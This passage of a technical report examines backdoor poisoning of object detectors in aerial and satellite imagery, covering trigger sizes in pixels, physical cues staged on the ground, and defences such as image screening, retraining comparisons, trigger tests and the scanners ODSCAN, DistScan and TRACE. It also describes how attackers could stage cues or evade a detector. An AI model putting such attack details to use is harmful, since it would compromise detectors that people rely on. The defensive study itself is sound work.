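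The street-level results apply to triggers and objects of certain sizes in pixels. In most of their tests, Dunnett and colleagues used 10% triggers and discarded any under 4 pixels, so an object's shorter side had to span at least 40 pixels. For an object whose shorter side is *w* metres, in an image with a ground sample distance of *g* metres, a trigger stays in the experiment only if

$$\frac{w}{g} \ge 40, \quad \text{that is,} \quad w \ge 40\,g$$

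Cheng and colleagues' main tests of clean-label disappearance used a minimum of 150 pixels. The table converts both limits into metres. Dräger and colleagues' study used two of the pixel sizes, 9 centimetres in aerial photographs of Vaihingen and 62 centimetres in satellite images of Zurich.

| Ground sample distance | Shorter side needed for 40 pixels | Shorter side needed for 150 pixels | Width of a 3.5-metre vehicle | Side of a 10% trigger on that vehicle |
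|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 cm | 2 m | 7.5 m | 70 pixels | 7 pixels |
| 9 cm | 3.6 m | 13.5 m | 39 pixels | 3.9 pixels |
| 30 cm | 12 m | 45 m | 12 pixels | 1.2 pixels |
| 62 cm | 24.8 m | 93 m | 6 pixels | 0.6 pixels |

At 30 centimetres per pixel, the 40-pixel limit excludes cars, trucks, buses, most small boats and even tennis courts, which are about 11 metres wide. Airliners, large ships, basketball courts and big storage tanks remain. The 150-pixel limit leaves little more than wide-body aircraft, very large ships and large buildings or sports grounds.

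At 5 centimetres per pixel, a typical resolution for low-flying aircraft and drones, the 3.5-metre vehicle spans 70 pixels and could carry a 7-pixel trigger. An ordinary car, 1.8 metres wide, spans 36 pixels and would still fall just short. The vehicle is still too narrow for Cheng and colleagues' test unless it is parked diagonally inside an upright box.

The trigger's size also depends on the type of box. At 30 centimetres per pixel, a 10% trigger on the diagonal truck would be 3.7 pixels wide if the program measures the upright box and 1.2 pixels if it measures the truck itself. Both are below the limit, but success rates for "10% triggers" in two aerial studies could refer to triggers of quite different sizes.

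The published success rates for clean-label disappearance attacks therefore come from objects that cover many more pixels than a truck does at 30-centimetre resolution. The researchers didn't test triggers under 4 pixels, so these results don't show whether such trucks are at risk.

Such small triggers may well be weak, because they look different from one image to the next. A 10% trigger on the 3.5-metre vehicle is 35 centimetres wide, only slightly more than one pixel. Suppose the roof has a brightness of 60 and the trigger 200. If the trigger completely covers one pixel, that pixel has a value of 200. If it is centred where four pixels meet, it covers about a third of each, and all four have values of about 108. These values change each time the vehicle parks or the satellite passes, and camera blur mixes them further. In the street-level experiments, drawn triggers had the same pixels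 in every image or changed in ways the researchers chose.

Detectors can make use of very few pixels. Researchers train them to find the tiny objects in the AI-TOD dataset, for example. An owner whose detector reliably finds vehicles 10 pixels long shouldn't assume that it will ignore a feature 4 pixels wide.

### Larger triggers and triggers beside the object

Dunnett and colleagues chose the 10% rule for their experiments, but an attacker need not follow it. At 30 centimetres per pixel, a 4-pixel trigger is 1.2 metres wide. On a 12-metre truck it would cover a third of the width but only 3.4% of the area. On a car 4.5 metres long and 1.8 metres wide it would cover 18% of the area. A trigger that covers more of the object is more likely to simply hide it, so a test with a large trigger needs a clean detector for comparison.

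A cue on the ground beside the object can be as large as the open space allows, and it covers none of the object. This may be easier with small objects, because a detector's prediction for a tiny vehicle draws on the ground around it. In a common YOLO design, the cells of the three output grids are 8, 16 and 32 input pixels wide, or 2.4, 4.8 and 9.6 metres at 30 centimetres per pixel, so a vehicle and a cue next to it will often share a cell.

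Attacks with false annotations provide direct evidence that a cue can work from a distance. In one infrared experiment, the trigger was a strip 6 pixels wide that affected objects within a set range of 150 pixels. The attack succeeded 95.2% of the time with a strip 20 pixels high and 91.5% with one 10 pixels high, but the shorter strip also lowered accuracy in detecting people in ordinary images by about 20 points. Some of NIST's triggers affect every object of the chosen class in the image.

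In both cases the attacker had changed the boxes of the nearby objects, which gave the detector examples of the behavior the attacker wanted. Correct annotations provide no such examples. It is unknown whether a cue learned on empty ground would later suppress the detection of a truck next to it, and the 4-pixel and 40-pixel limits are irrelevant to that question.

### Nearly constant size

In street photographs, a car can be 20 pixels wide in the distance and 500 pixels wide up close. In overhead images with a fixed ground sample distance, a truck of a given model has nearly the same size in pixels wherever it appears, and so does a cue on the ground. A cue 1.2 metres wide is 4 pixels wide at 30 centimetres per pixel.

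In Dunnett and colleagues' re-test, the original clean-label attack was much weaker when the trigger's size differed from the size used in training. An attacker who stages scenes wouldn't face that mismatch if the target uses images from one satellite, which could help the attack. The results for fixed-size triggers are therefore the better comparison on this point, but they come from tests with large objects, a digital patch and far more poisoned images than one site is likely to supply.

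The cue's size in pixels varies more when owners combine image sources. The same 1.2-metre cue is 2.4 pixels wide at 50 centimetres per pixel and about 2 pixels wide in the Zurich images. In AID the ground sample distance ranges from 0.5 to 8 metres, and at the coarse end the cue is much smaller than a pixel. Many training programs also enlarge and shrink images at random, which would vary the cue's size too. The re-test with random patch sizes suggests that this variation doesn't necessarily weaken the backdoor.

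The camera's position and the passage of time still change how a cue looks. Xu, Bai and colleagues (2022) report in *AI Security for Geoscience and Remote Sensing* that Czaja and colleagues named viewpoint geometry and change over time as the main challenges for physical adversarial examples in remote sensing. A fixed ground sample distance removes only the part of the viewpoint problem that comes from distance. A satellite image taken from the side shows walls as well as roofs, and each pixel covers more ground than in an image taken from directly overhead. For each site that outsiders control, an assessor can check the range of viewing angles and pixel sizes in the owner's image records.

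## Screening the training images and testing the trained detector

The owner's image records are also the place to start a defence, because an attacker who only stages scenes has to leave the cue on ground that the owner photographed. The owner can list the suspect images, check how annotators labelled them, screen the pixels, test the trained detector and monitor the images it receives in use. Researchers have tested some of these steps on planted backdoors. The others, marked in the table, are proposals based on how detectors learn.

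| Step | What the owner needs | Support |
|---|---|---|
| List images of ground that others controlled | Place and date of each image | Reasoned proposal |
| Change annotation practice | Annotators' time | Reasoned proposal |
| Screen images for odd patches | Some images known to be clean | Tested on pasted patches |
| Compare detectors trained with and without a site | Several training runs | Reasoned proposal |
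| Test with candidate triggers | Objects photographed with and without the cue | Common in attack research; the plan below is a calculation |
| Scan the finished model | Access to the model | Tested on backdoors whose makers changed annotations or controlled training |
| Check images in use | Dozens of extra detector runs per image | Tested on the same kinds of backdoor |

### Listing ground that someone else controlled

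For each training tile, the owner records the place, the date and who controlled the ground. The exposure estimate described earlier then gives each party's share of the tiles and of each class. Grouping by party instead of by site makes sense because one organisation with 20 depots can place the same cue at all of them.

The owner should group tiles of unknown origin together and treat them as coming from one suspect source until someone has traced them. If 1,200 of 20,000 tiles have no recorded location, they make up 6% of the set. That is more than the 5% poisoning rate at which Cheng and colleagues' disappearance attack hid more than 90% of the patched objects from YOLOv3.

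The list can't show who parked a lorry overnight in a public car park. It also works poorly for downloaded data. In the final report of the US TrojAI programme, Reese and colleagues consider it impractical for any single organisation to vet public datasets and pretrained models fully. The owner may discover a gap in the list later, after finding the same unusual object at sites recorded under different parties.

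### Changing how annotators work

A second annotator helps most with missed objects. They should start from the image without the first annotator's boxes and classes, since people sometimes accept a class more readily when someone has already proposed it. In the earlier example, annotators missed 60 of 100 trucks with an orange square. If a second annotator independently missed the same share, 36 trucks would stay unboxed, and training would move the detector's confidence in trucks with the square towards 0.64 instead of 0.40.

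Real annotators tend to miss the same objects, so the gain would be smaller. A second annotator also can't help with a cue on bare ground or with a convincing decoy.

The owner can mask doubtful objects by leaving their regions out of the training loss, so that they count as neither object nor background. In the worked example with the unboxed trailer, masking would lower the objectness loss from 0.399 to 0.219 and stop the trailer from reducing the model's response to truck-like features. Faster R-CNN already leaves out anchors that have a moderate overlap with the labeled boxes, so some training programs have a similar mechanism.

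If trailers are masked, the detector never learns that they aren't trucks and may report them as trucks. Masking therefore suits objects that are nearly hidden or that annotators disagree about. For a common item that annotators can identify, the owner could add a class such as "trailer" and box each example. The detector then learns to report the item instead of treating it as empty ground, although nobody has shown here that this stops the item from hiding a truck beneath it.

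The owner can also look for unboxed items that recur. A program lists the unboxed regions that a detector identifies as objects, groups those that look alike, and counts how often each kind occurs on each party's ground. The detector should not have trained on the same tiles, since a poisoned detector may have learned to ignore the item the owner is looking for. One solution is to divide the parties into five groups and train five detectors, each without a different group's images. Each detector then searches the tiles from the group left out of its training.

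An item that is common on one party's land and absent elsewhere is worth testing, but it may well be harmless, such as a company's standard container or fleet colour. The search will miss a cue that no detector detects as an object, such as a faint change in ground texture.

The owner can find annotation failures by comparing sites. If annotators normally miss 5% of objects, rechecking 40 objects at a site should turn up about two missing boxes. The chance of finding five or more is less than 5%, so a site with that many deserves a closer look.

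### The TNO study and its image screen

*AutoDetect*, a 2025 study by Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues at the Dutch research organisation TNO, tested an attack on military object detectors and a method for screening their training images. The researchers collected 1,456 public images of vehicles with 2,438 annotated objects in three classes: civilian car, military truck and tank. Most of the images were taken from the ground, and the vehicles in them were fairly large.

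The attack was a version of Chan and colleagues' global misclassification attack. A program blended a colourful patch, 10 to 50 pixels wide, into the top-left corner of some training images and changed the object labels in those images to "military truck". The researchers then fine-tuned pretrained YOLOv3 and YOLOv10 detectors for 30 epochs.

The table gives the attacker's best result at each poisoning rate. It reports accuracy as F1, a score from 0 to 100 that combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of objects found. Without poisoning, F1 was 94.2 for YOLOv3 and 94.9 for YOLOv10.

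| Detector | Images poisoned | Highest ASR | Patch width | F1 on clean images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 30% | 28.9% | 15 pixels | 80.1 |
| YOLOv3 | 40% | 52.2% | 50 pixels | 71.5 |
| YOLOv10 | 20% | 10.0% | 30 pixels | 87.9 |
| YOLOv10 | 30% | 39.4% | 10 pixels | 79.9 |
| YOLOv10 | 40% | 49.5% | 35 pixels | 69.1 |

An owner with a correctly labelled test set would notice F1 falling by 15 points or more. The 39.4% looks like an outlier, since the next-best patch size at that rate reached 24.0%. The researchers found no clear relation between patch size and success.

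Even these rates may overstate the patch's effect. In many cases, the detectors misclassified clean images as "military truck" at least as often as patched ones. Liezenga and colleagues therefore suspect that the false labels caused most of the errors and that the patch contributed little.

The threat described in the study includes an adversary who attaches physical patches to vehicles or buildings that the defender will probably photograph, but the experiments didn't include such patches. The attack's poor results therefore don't show that military detectors resist scenes staged this way.

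The screen, AutoDetect, needs only images, not a detector. It uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and tries to rebuild it. The researchers trained the autoencoder on COCO, so it rebuilds ordinary pictures well and unfamiliar patterns badly. A 25-by-25-pixel window slides over each 320-by-320-pixel image, and the program averages the rebuilding error inside the window. It then compares the highest average with the errors on a set of clean images. For the military vehicles, 99 clean images were enough to set this reference.

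The researchers scored each method by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random poisoned image as more suspicious than a random clean one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. AutoDetect scored 0.941 on the military vehicles, 0.965 on COCO and 0.970 on PASCAL VOC. PAD, an existing method for locating patches, scored 0.902, 0.633 and 0.725.

These scores come from test sets in which half the images carried a patch. Real training sets contain far less poison, so false alarms matter more. On VOC, AutoDetect classified 95% of the images correctly. Suppose it had the same 5% error rate on both clean and poisoned tiles in a set of 20,000, 60 of which carry a cue. It would flag 57 of the 60, along with 997 clean tiles, so only about one flagged tile in 18 would carry the cue. A person could still review the roughly 1,050 flagged tiles instead of all 20,000.

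Small patches are a greater problem. With the 25-pixel window on COCO, the AUROC fell from 0.965 for a 25-pixel patch to 0.802 at 20 pixels, 0.527 at 15 and 0.503 at 10. A 10-pixel window raised the AUROC for the 10-pixel patch only to 0.632. Liezenga and colleagues question whether such small patches can poison a detector effectively enough to matter, but their own 39.4% result came from a 10-pixel patch. In an overhead image at 30 centimetres per pixel, 25 pixels is 7.5 metres and 10 pixels is 3 metres, so many plausible cues would be so small that the screen does little better than guessing.

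### Why a real object can pass the screen

A pasted patch differs from the picture around it, and may have overly sharp edges, colours that don't match the lighting, or no shadow. A tarpaulin that was really on the ground has the same lighting, blur and noise as the rest of the photograph, because the same camera recorded them together.

The screen also checks each image separately, so it cannot detect a pattern that appears only across tiles. A blue tarpaulin in a yard is ordinary, but it might be suspicious that the same tarpaulin appears in 60 tiles and only on one party's ground. If some of those tiles are among the clean reference images, the screen will treat the tarpaulin as even more normal.

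Liezenga and colleagues say it is unclear whether AutoDetect would detect physical patches, and they expect it to do poorly on attacks that don't use patches. In their tests, the banana patch was harder to find than the chessboard patch, which had stronger contrast. If AutoDetect doesn't flag an image, that is only weak evidence that the scene wasn't staged, so searching for recurring items suits this threat better. AutoDetect is still useful for image files from outsiders, but the owner should also inspect those files at training size and use the safer resizing methods described earlier.

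### Detectors trained with and without a site

If a party's images look suspicious, the owner can train one detector on all the data and another without that party's tiles, then test both on the same test images. This proposal is based on reasoning. The owner doesn't have to know whether a missed object, a decoy or a cue on bare ground caused the problem, but the test images must contain the cue.

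The owner needs four results, because the cue may hide a truck from any detector. The figures here are invented:

| Trucks missed | Detector trained without the site | Detector trained with the site |
|---|---|---|
| Without the cue | 5% | 5% |
| With the cue | 8% | 30% |

When trucks carry the cue, the miss rate of the detector trained without the site's images rises by 3 percentage points, presumably because the cue covers or changes part of the truck. The miss rate of the detector trained with those images rises by 25 points, so the images seem to have added 22 points.

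Two training runs on the same data also give slightly different detectors, so the owner should repeat each run, perhaps three times, and make the same comparison with a trusted site of similar size left out. If the gap for the suspect site is no larger than for the trusted site, the test has found no evidence of poisoning.

An owner with many suspect parties can use binary search to find the source of a backdoor. With 32 parties, the owner retrains the detector without the images from 16 of them, checks whether the backdoor effect disappears, and repeats this within the half that caused it. Five rounds identify the party if only one is responsible. The search can fail if several parties contributed, because removing some of them may weaken the backdoor without eliminating it.

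A backdoor in the pretrained weights would also go undetected, because both detectors start from the same weights. Cheng and colleagues found that fine-tuning on clean data left a backdoor largely intact, so training on either set might not remove it. Comparing detectors fine-tuned from two unrelated pretrained models could expose the backdoor.

When the owner doesn't know the cue, running both detectors on new images of the suspect party's ground is still worthwhile. Objects found by the detector trained without images of that site but missed by the other are good candidates for inspection. Training on images of a site should normally help a detector there, so a pattern of extra misses by the detector trained on them would be odd.

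### Testing a candidate trigger: how many objects

The search for recurring items and the comparison of detectors both produce candidate triggers. The owner can test for a disappearance attack by photographing objects with and without each candidate, and for a generation attack by photographing the candidate alone on empty ground. Pasting a candidate into existing images takes less work, but the re-tests showed that detectors can respond differently to drawn and real triggers, so a negative result with a pasted candidate doesn't rule it out.

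Suppose the detector normally misses 5% of trucks, and the owner wants to know whether a candidate cue raises this to 20%. The test uses *n* trucks with the cue, and the owner raises an alarm if the detector misses at least *c* of them. If each truck has the same chance *p* of being missed, the probability of an alarm is

$$P(\text{alarm}) = \sum_{k=c}^{n} \binom{n}{k} p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

With *p* = 0.05 this gives the chance of a false alarm, and with *p* = 0.20 the chance of catching the backdoor.

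| Trucks with the cue | Alarm at | False alarm if the true rate is 5% | Alarm if the true rate is 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 misses | 1.2% | 32% |
| 20 | 4 misses | 1.6% | 59% |
| 28 | 4 misses | 4.9% | 84% |
| 40 | 5 misses | 4.8% | 92% |
| 65 | 9 misses | 0.5% | 92% |

Forty trucks are a reasonable number for one candidate. The owner would expect two misses at a 5% miss rate and eight at 20%. Ten trucks are too few, because the test would overlook a real rise to 20% about two times in three. Even if the detector finds all 40, the true miss rate could be as high as 7% (the upper end of a one-sided 95% interval).

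The plan assumes that the owner already knows the 5% rate, for trucks of the same kind in similar scenes. If the owner has to measure it in the same test, on a separate group of trucks without the cue, an approximate formula for the size of each group is

$$n = \frac{\left(1.645\sqrt{2\bar{p}(1-\bar{p})} + 1.282\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0) + p_1(1-p_1)}\right)^2}{(p_1-p_0)^2}$$

where *p*₀ is 0.05, *p*₁ is 0.20 and their average $\bar{p}$ is 0.125. The constants correspond to a false-alarm rate of 5% and a 90% chance of detecting the rise. The result is about 82 trucks in each group. To separate 5% from 10% when the 5% is already known would take roughly 220 trucks with the cue, so a small test can't rule out a weak backdoor.

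These numbers are counts of independent observations. Five trucks in one image share the same light and ground, so the detector may miss them together. If the 40 trucks come from eight images with five trucks each, and outcomes within an image have a correlation of 0.5, they carry about as much information as 13 independent trucks. Four overlapping tiles of the same truck count as one truck.

An owner who tests ten candidates is also more likely to get a false alarm. If each test has a 4.8% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in ten tests is about 39%. The rule in the last row of the table, with 65 trucks and nine misses, lowers this chance to about 5%.

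Before the test, the owner should also decide what counts as a miss and set the reporting threshold to the one used in normal operation. The test covers only the cues that someone thought to try.

### Scanning the finished model

Model scanners look for a backdoor without a list of candidates. Reese and colleagues describe two main approaches, weight analysis and trigger inversion. Weight analysis looks for statistical anomalies in the model's parameters. It is fast and works best when the defender has reference models, but it is much less effective on large models. Trigger inversion searches for a patch that makes the model misbehave. It needs more computing, but Reese and colleagues consider it arguably the most successful approach in the programme's competitions.

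Django and ODSCAN use trigger inversion on object detectors. Both need access to the model's weights and to training data, as Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models*, and an owner who trained the detector has these.

The search is large because the scanner must find both the class the trigger affects and the class it produces. DOTA-v2.0's 18 classes give 306 ordered pairs, and COCO's 80 classes give 6,320. ODSCAN therefore begins with a quick check on a few clean images and keeps only the most suspicious pairs. For each remaining pair, it places a patch on or near objects and adjusts the patch's pixels and polygon shape to turn one class into the other. It starts with all of the detector's candidate boxes, then focuses on those that respond most.

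A successful patch doesn't prove that anyone planted a backdoor. A search can find patches that work more than half the time on ordinary detectors, while its reconstruction of a planted trigger often works only 50% to 70% of the time. ODSCAN distinguishes the two cases by using the detector's confidence as well as the success rate. Reese and colleagues report that false positives were a major problem throughout TrojAI, and that models can learn exploitable shortcuts from ordinary data, such as relying on grass to recognize cows when the training images always show cows on grass.

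The same report, by ODSCAN's developers, gives results for 594 detectors from two rounds of the competition, 290 of them poisoned. ODSCAN classified 94% correctly on average, compared with 61% for six scanners adapted from image classification. Its AUROC was 0.951 in round 10, just behind a customised version of itself, and 0.926 in round 13, where it ranked first. Round 10 allowed ten minutes per model. ODSCAN took a few hundred seconds, whereas some of the older scanners would have needed an average of 50 hours. Round 13 used a wider range of datasets and model designs, but the results include no separate figure for aerial detectors.

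A later test by other researchers gave much worse results. In *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran ODSCAN on detectors with backdoors that affect a whole scene. It flagged no poisoned models in any of the 12 settings. In 18 further settings, including Chan and colleagues' attacks that affect single objects, its mean AUROC was 0.58. Wang and colleagues attribute this partly to ODSCAN's assumption that the trigger is a single-colour patch that turns one known class into another, and partly to the difficulty of searching for a trigger of unknown size and shape. The TrojAI teams had worked on competition models whose triggers were mostly polygon patches, so the 94% may not carry over to an unfamiliar backdoor. Wang and colleagues were comparing ODSCAN with their own scanner, and they did not test Django.

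Their scanner, DistScan, counts the classes in the detector's raw predictions on clean images, before non-maximum suppression, and compares the class shares with those in the training annotations. A large mismatch suggests a backdoor. Average accuracy was 97% on the whole-scene attacks, and the mean AUROC was 0.87 in the 18 further settings. The 97% is somewhat inflated because the researchers chose each threshold to maximize accuracy on the same models they were testing.

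DistScan suits an owner who trained the detector and therefore has the class counts. It may work less well against staged scenes because Wang and colleagues used strong backdoors, keeping only poisoned models whose mAP fell below 5% on images with the trigger. A backdoor that hides some trucks when a cue is present might shift the class shares too little to notice. Natural differences between the validation images and the training set also shift the shares, and the ground in overhead images may vary greatly from one region to the next.

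Neither set of results covers a clean-label attack. The TrojAI triggers were digital, and the programme's makers changed the annotations to plant them. Wang and colleagues assumed an attacker with full control of the training process. Since a scan can miss a backdoor, a clean result is not a good reason to dismiss a positive test with a real cue.

An owner can check the scanner by training a copy of the detector on the same kind of images, planting a backdoor in it, and running the scanner on that copy. If the scanner misses the known backdoor, its clean result on the real detector is weak evidence that the detector has no backdoor. This check is a proposal, though NIST's published models serve a similar purpose for testing tools.

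If the scanner finds something, removing it from the model is harder than detecting it. Reese and colleagues consider it an unsolved problem to remove it completely without harming normal performance. An owner who still has the training data can leave out the suspect images and retrain from weights with a known history, which is more reliable than trying to repair the poisoned model.

### Checking images while the detector is in use

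Chan and colleagues proposed Detector Cleanse, which checks incoming images without needing access to the model's internals. It blends each detected object with features from clean objects and measures how uncertain the predicted class becomes. It flags predictions that stay unusually certain or become unusually uncertain. According to Liezenga and colleagues, Chan and colleagues reported an accuracy of up to 83% on VOC. Zhang and colleagues argue that the method relies on knowing how the attack works, because it uses different criteria for different attacks.

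TRACE looks for false objects and hidden ones in different ways. To find false objects, it blends the image with many other backgrounds at low opacity and tracks the detector's confidence in each reported object. Confidence in an ordinary car changes with the background, but confidence in a false object caused by a trigger stays almost constant. Confidence in stop signs is also unusually stable, so TRACE ignores objects that closely match a reference picture of their class.

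To check for triggers that make objects disappear, TRACE pastes a stop sign at many places in the image. On a clean image, the detector finds the sign almost anywhere. Near a disappearance trigger, the detector's confidence in the sign drops, but when the sign completely covers the trigger, the detector finds the sign again. It may also find objects that the trigger had hidden. Large changes of this kind raise the suspicion score.

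Zhang and colleagues tested TRACE on 42 backdoored detectors and seven attacks. The table gives the AUROC on COCO.

| | YOLOv5 | DETR | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRACE, average over seven attacks | 0.900 | 0.824 | 0.849 |
| Detector Cleanse, same average | 0.657 | 0.635 | 0.633 |
| TRACE, disappearance with a patch | 0.880 | 0.857 | 0.856 |
| TRACE, disappearance with ordinary objects as the trigger | 0.817 | 0.756 | 0.750 |

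The low scores for Detector Cleanse come from Zhang and colleagues' own reconstruction, because its official code wasn't public.

The last row, the label-only attack by Chen and colleagues, is the most relevant to a staged scene. TRACE does noticeably worse against it than against most patches. *Supplementary Material for "Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models"* explains that the same objects are both normal content and the trigger, which makes the two harder to tell apart. The supplement also shows that every tested attack changed the annotations or controlled the training, so the results don't cover clean-label backdoors. They don't cover weak backdoors either, because the researchers kept the ASR above 90%.

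An attacker who controls the training can weaken TRACE further by adding a term to the loss. In one setting, the disappearance attack had a success rate of 75.2% while TRACE's AUROC fell to 0.576, close to guessing. Zhang and colleagues describe TRACE as resistant because a stronger term also reduces the attack's success.

TRACE would need changes before it could check overhead images. An aerial detector is unlikely to have been trained on stop signs, so the owner would have to find another object that it detects reliably on almost any background. The blended backgrounds would have to be overhead views, and the pasted object would have to be scaled to match the image's ground sample distance. Nobody has reported whether the method still works when a truck is 12 pixels wide.

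TRACE also takes considerable computation. In the setting the researchers recommend, it uses 30 backgrounds and 50 rounds of pasted objects, or about 80 extra runs of the detector per image. A scene cut into 1,000 tiles would need about 80,000 extra runs. An owner could reduce this by checking only the tiles that show ground a suspect party controls.

Whether or not the owner uses an automatic check, a person can regularly count the objects in a random sample of tiles from each party's sites and compare the count with the detector's. This is a proposal, but it measures the failure directly. The 40-object rule applies too. If the detector normally misses 5% of trucks but misses five of 40 in separate images of one party's sites, the owner has reason to inspect those images for a shared cue and test that cue on trucks elsewhere.
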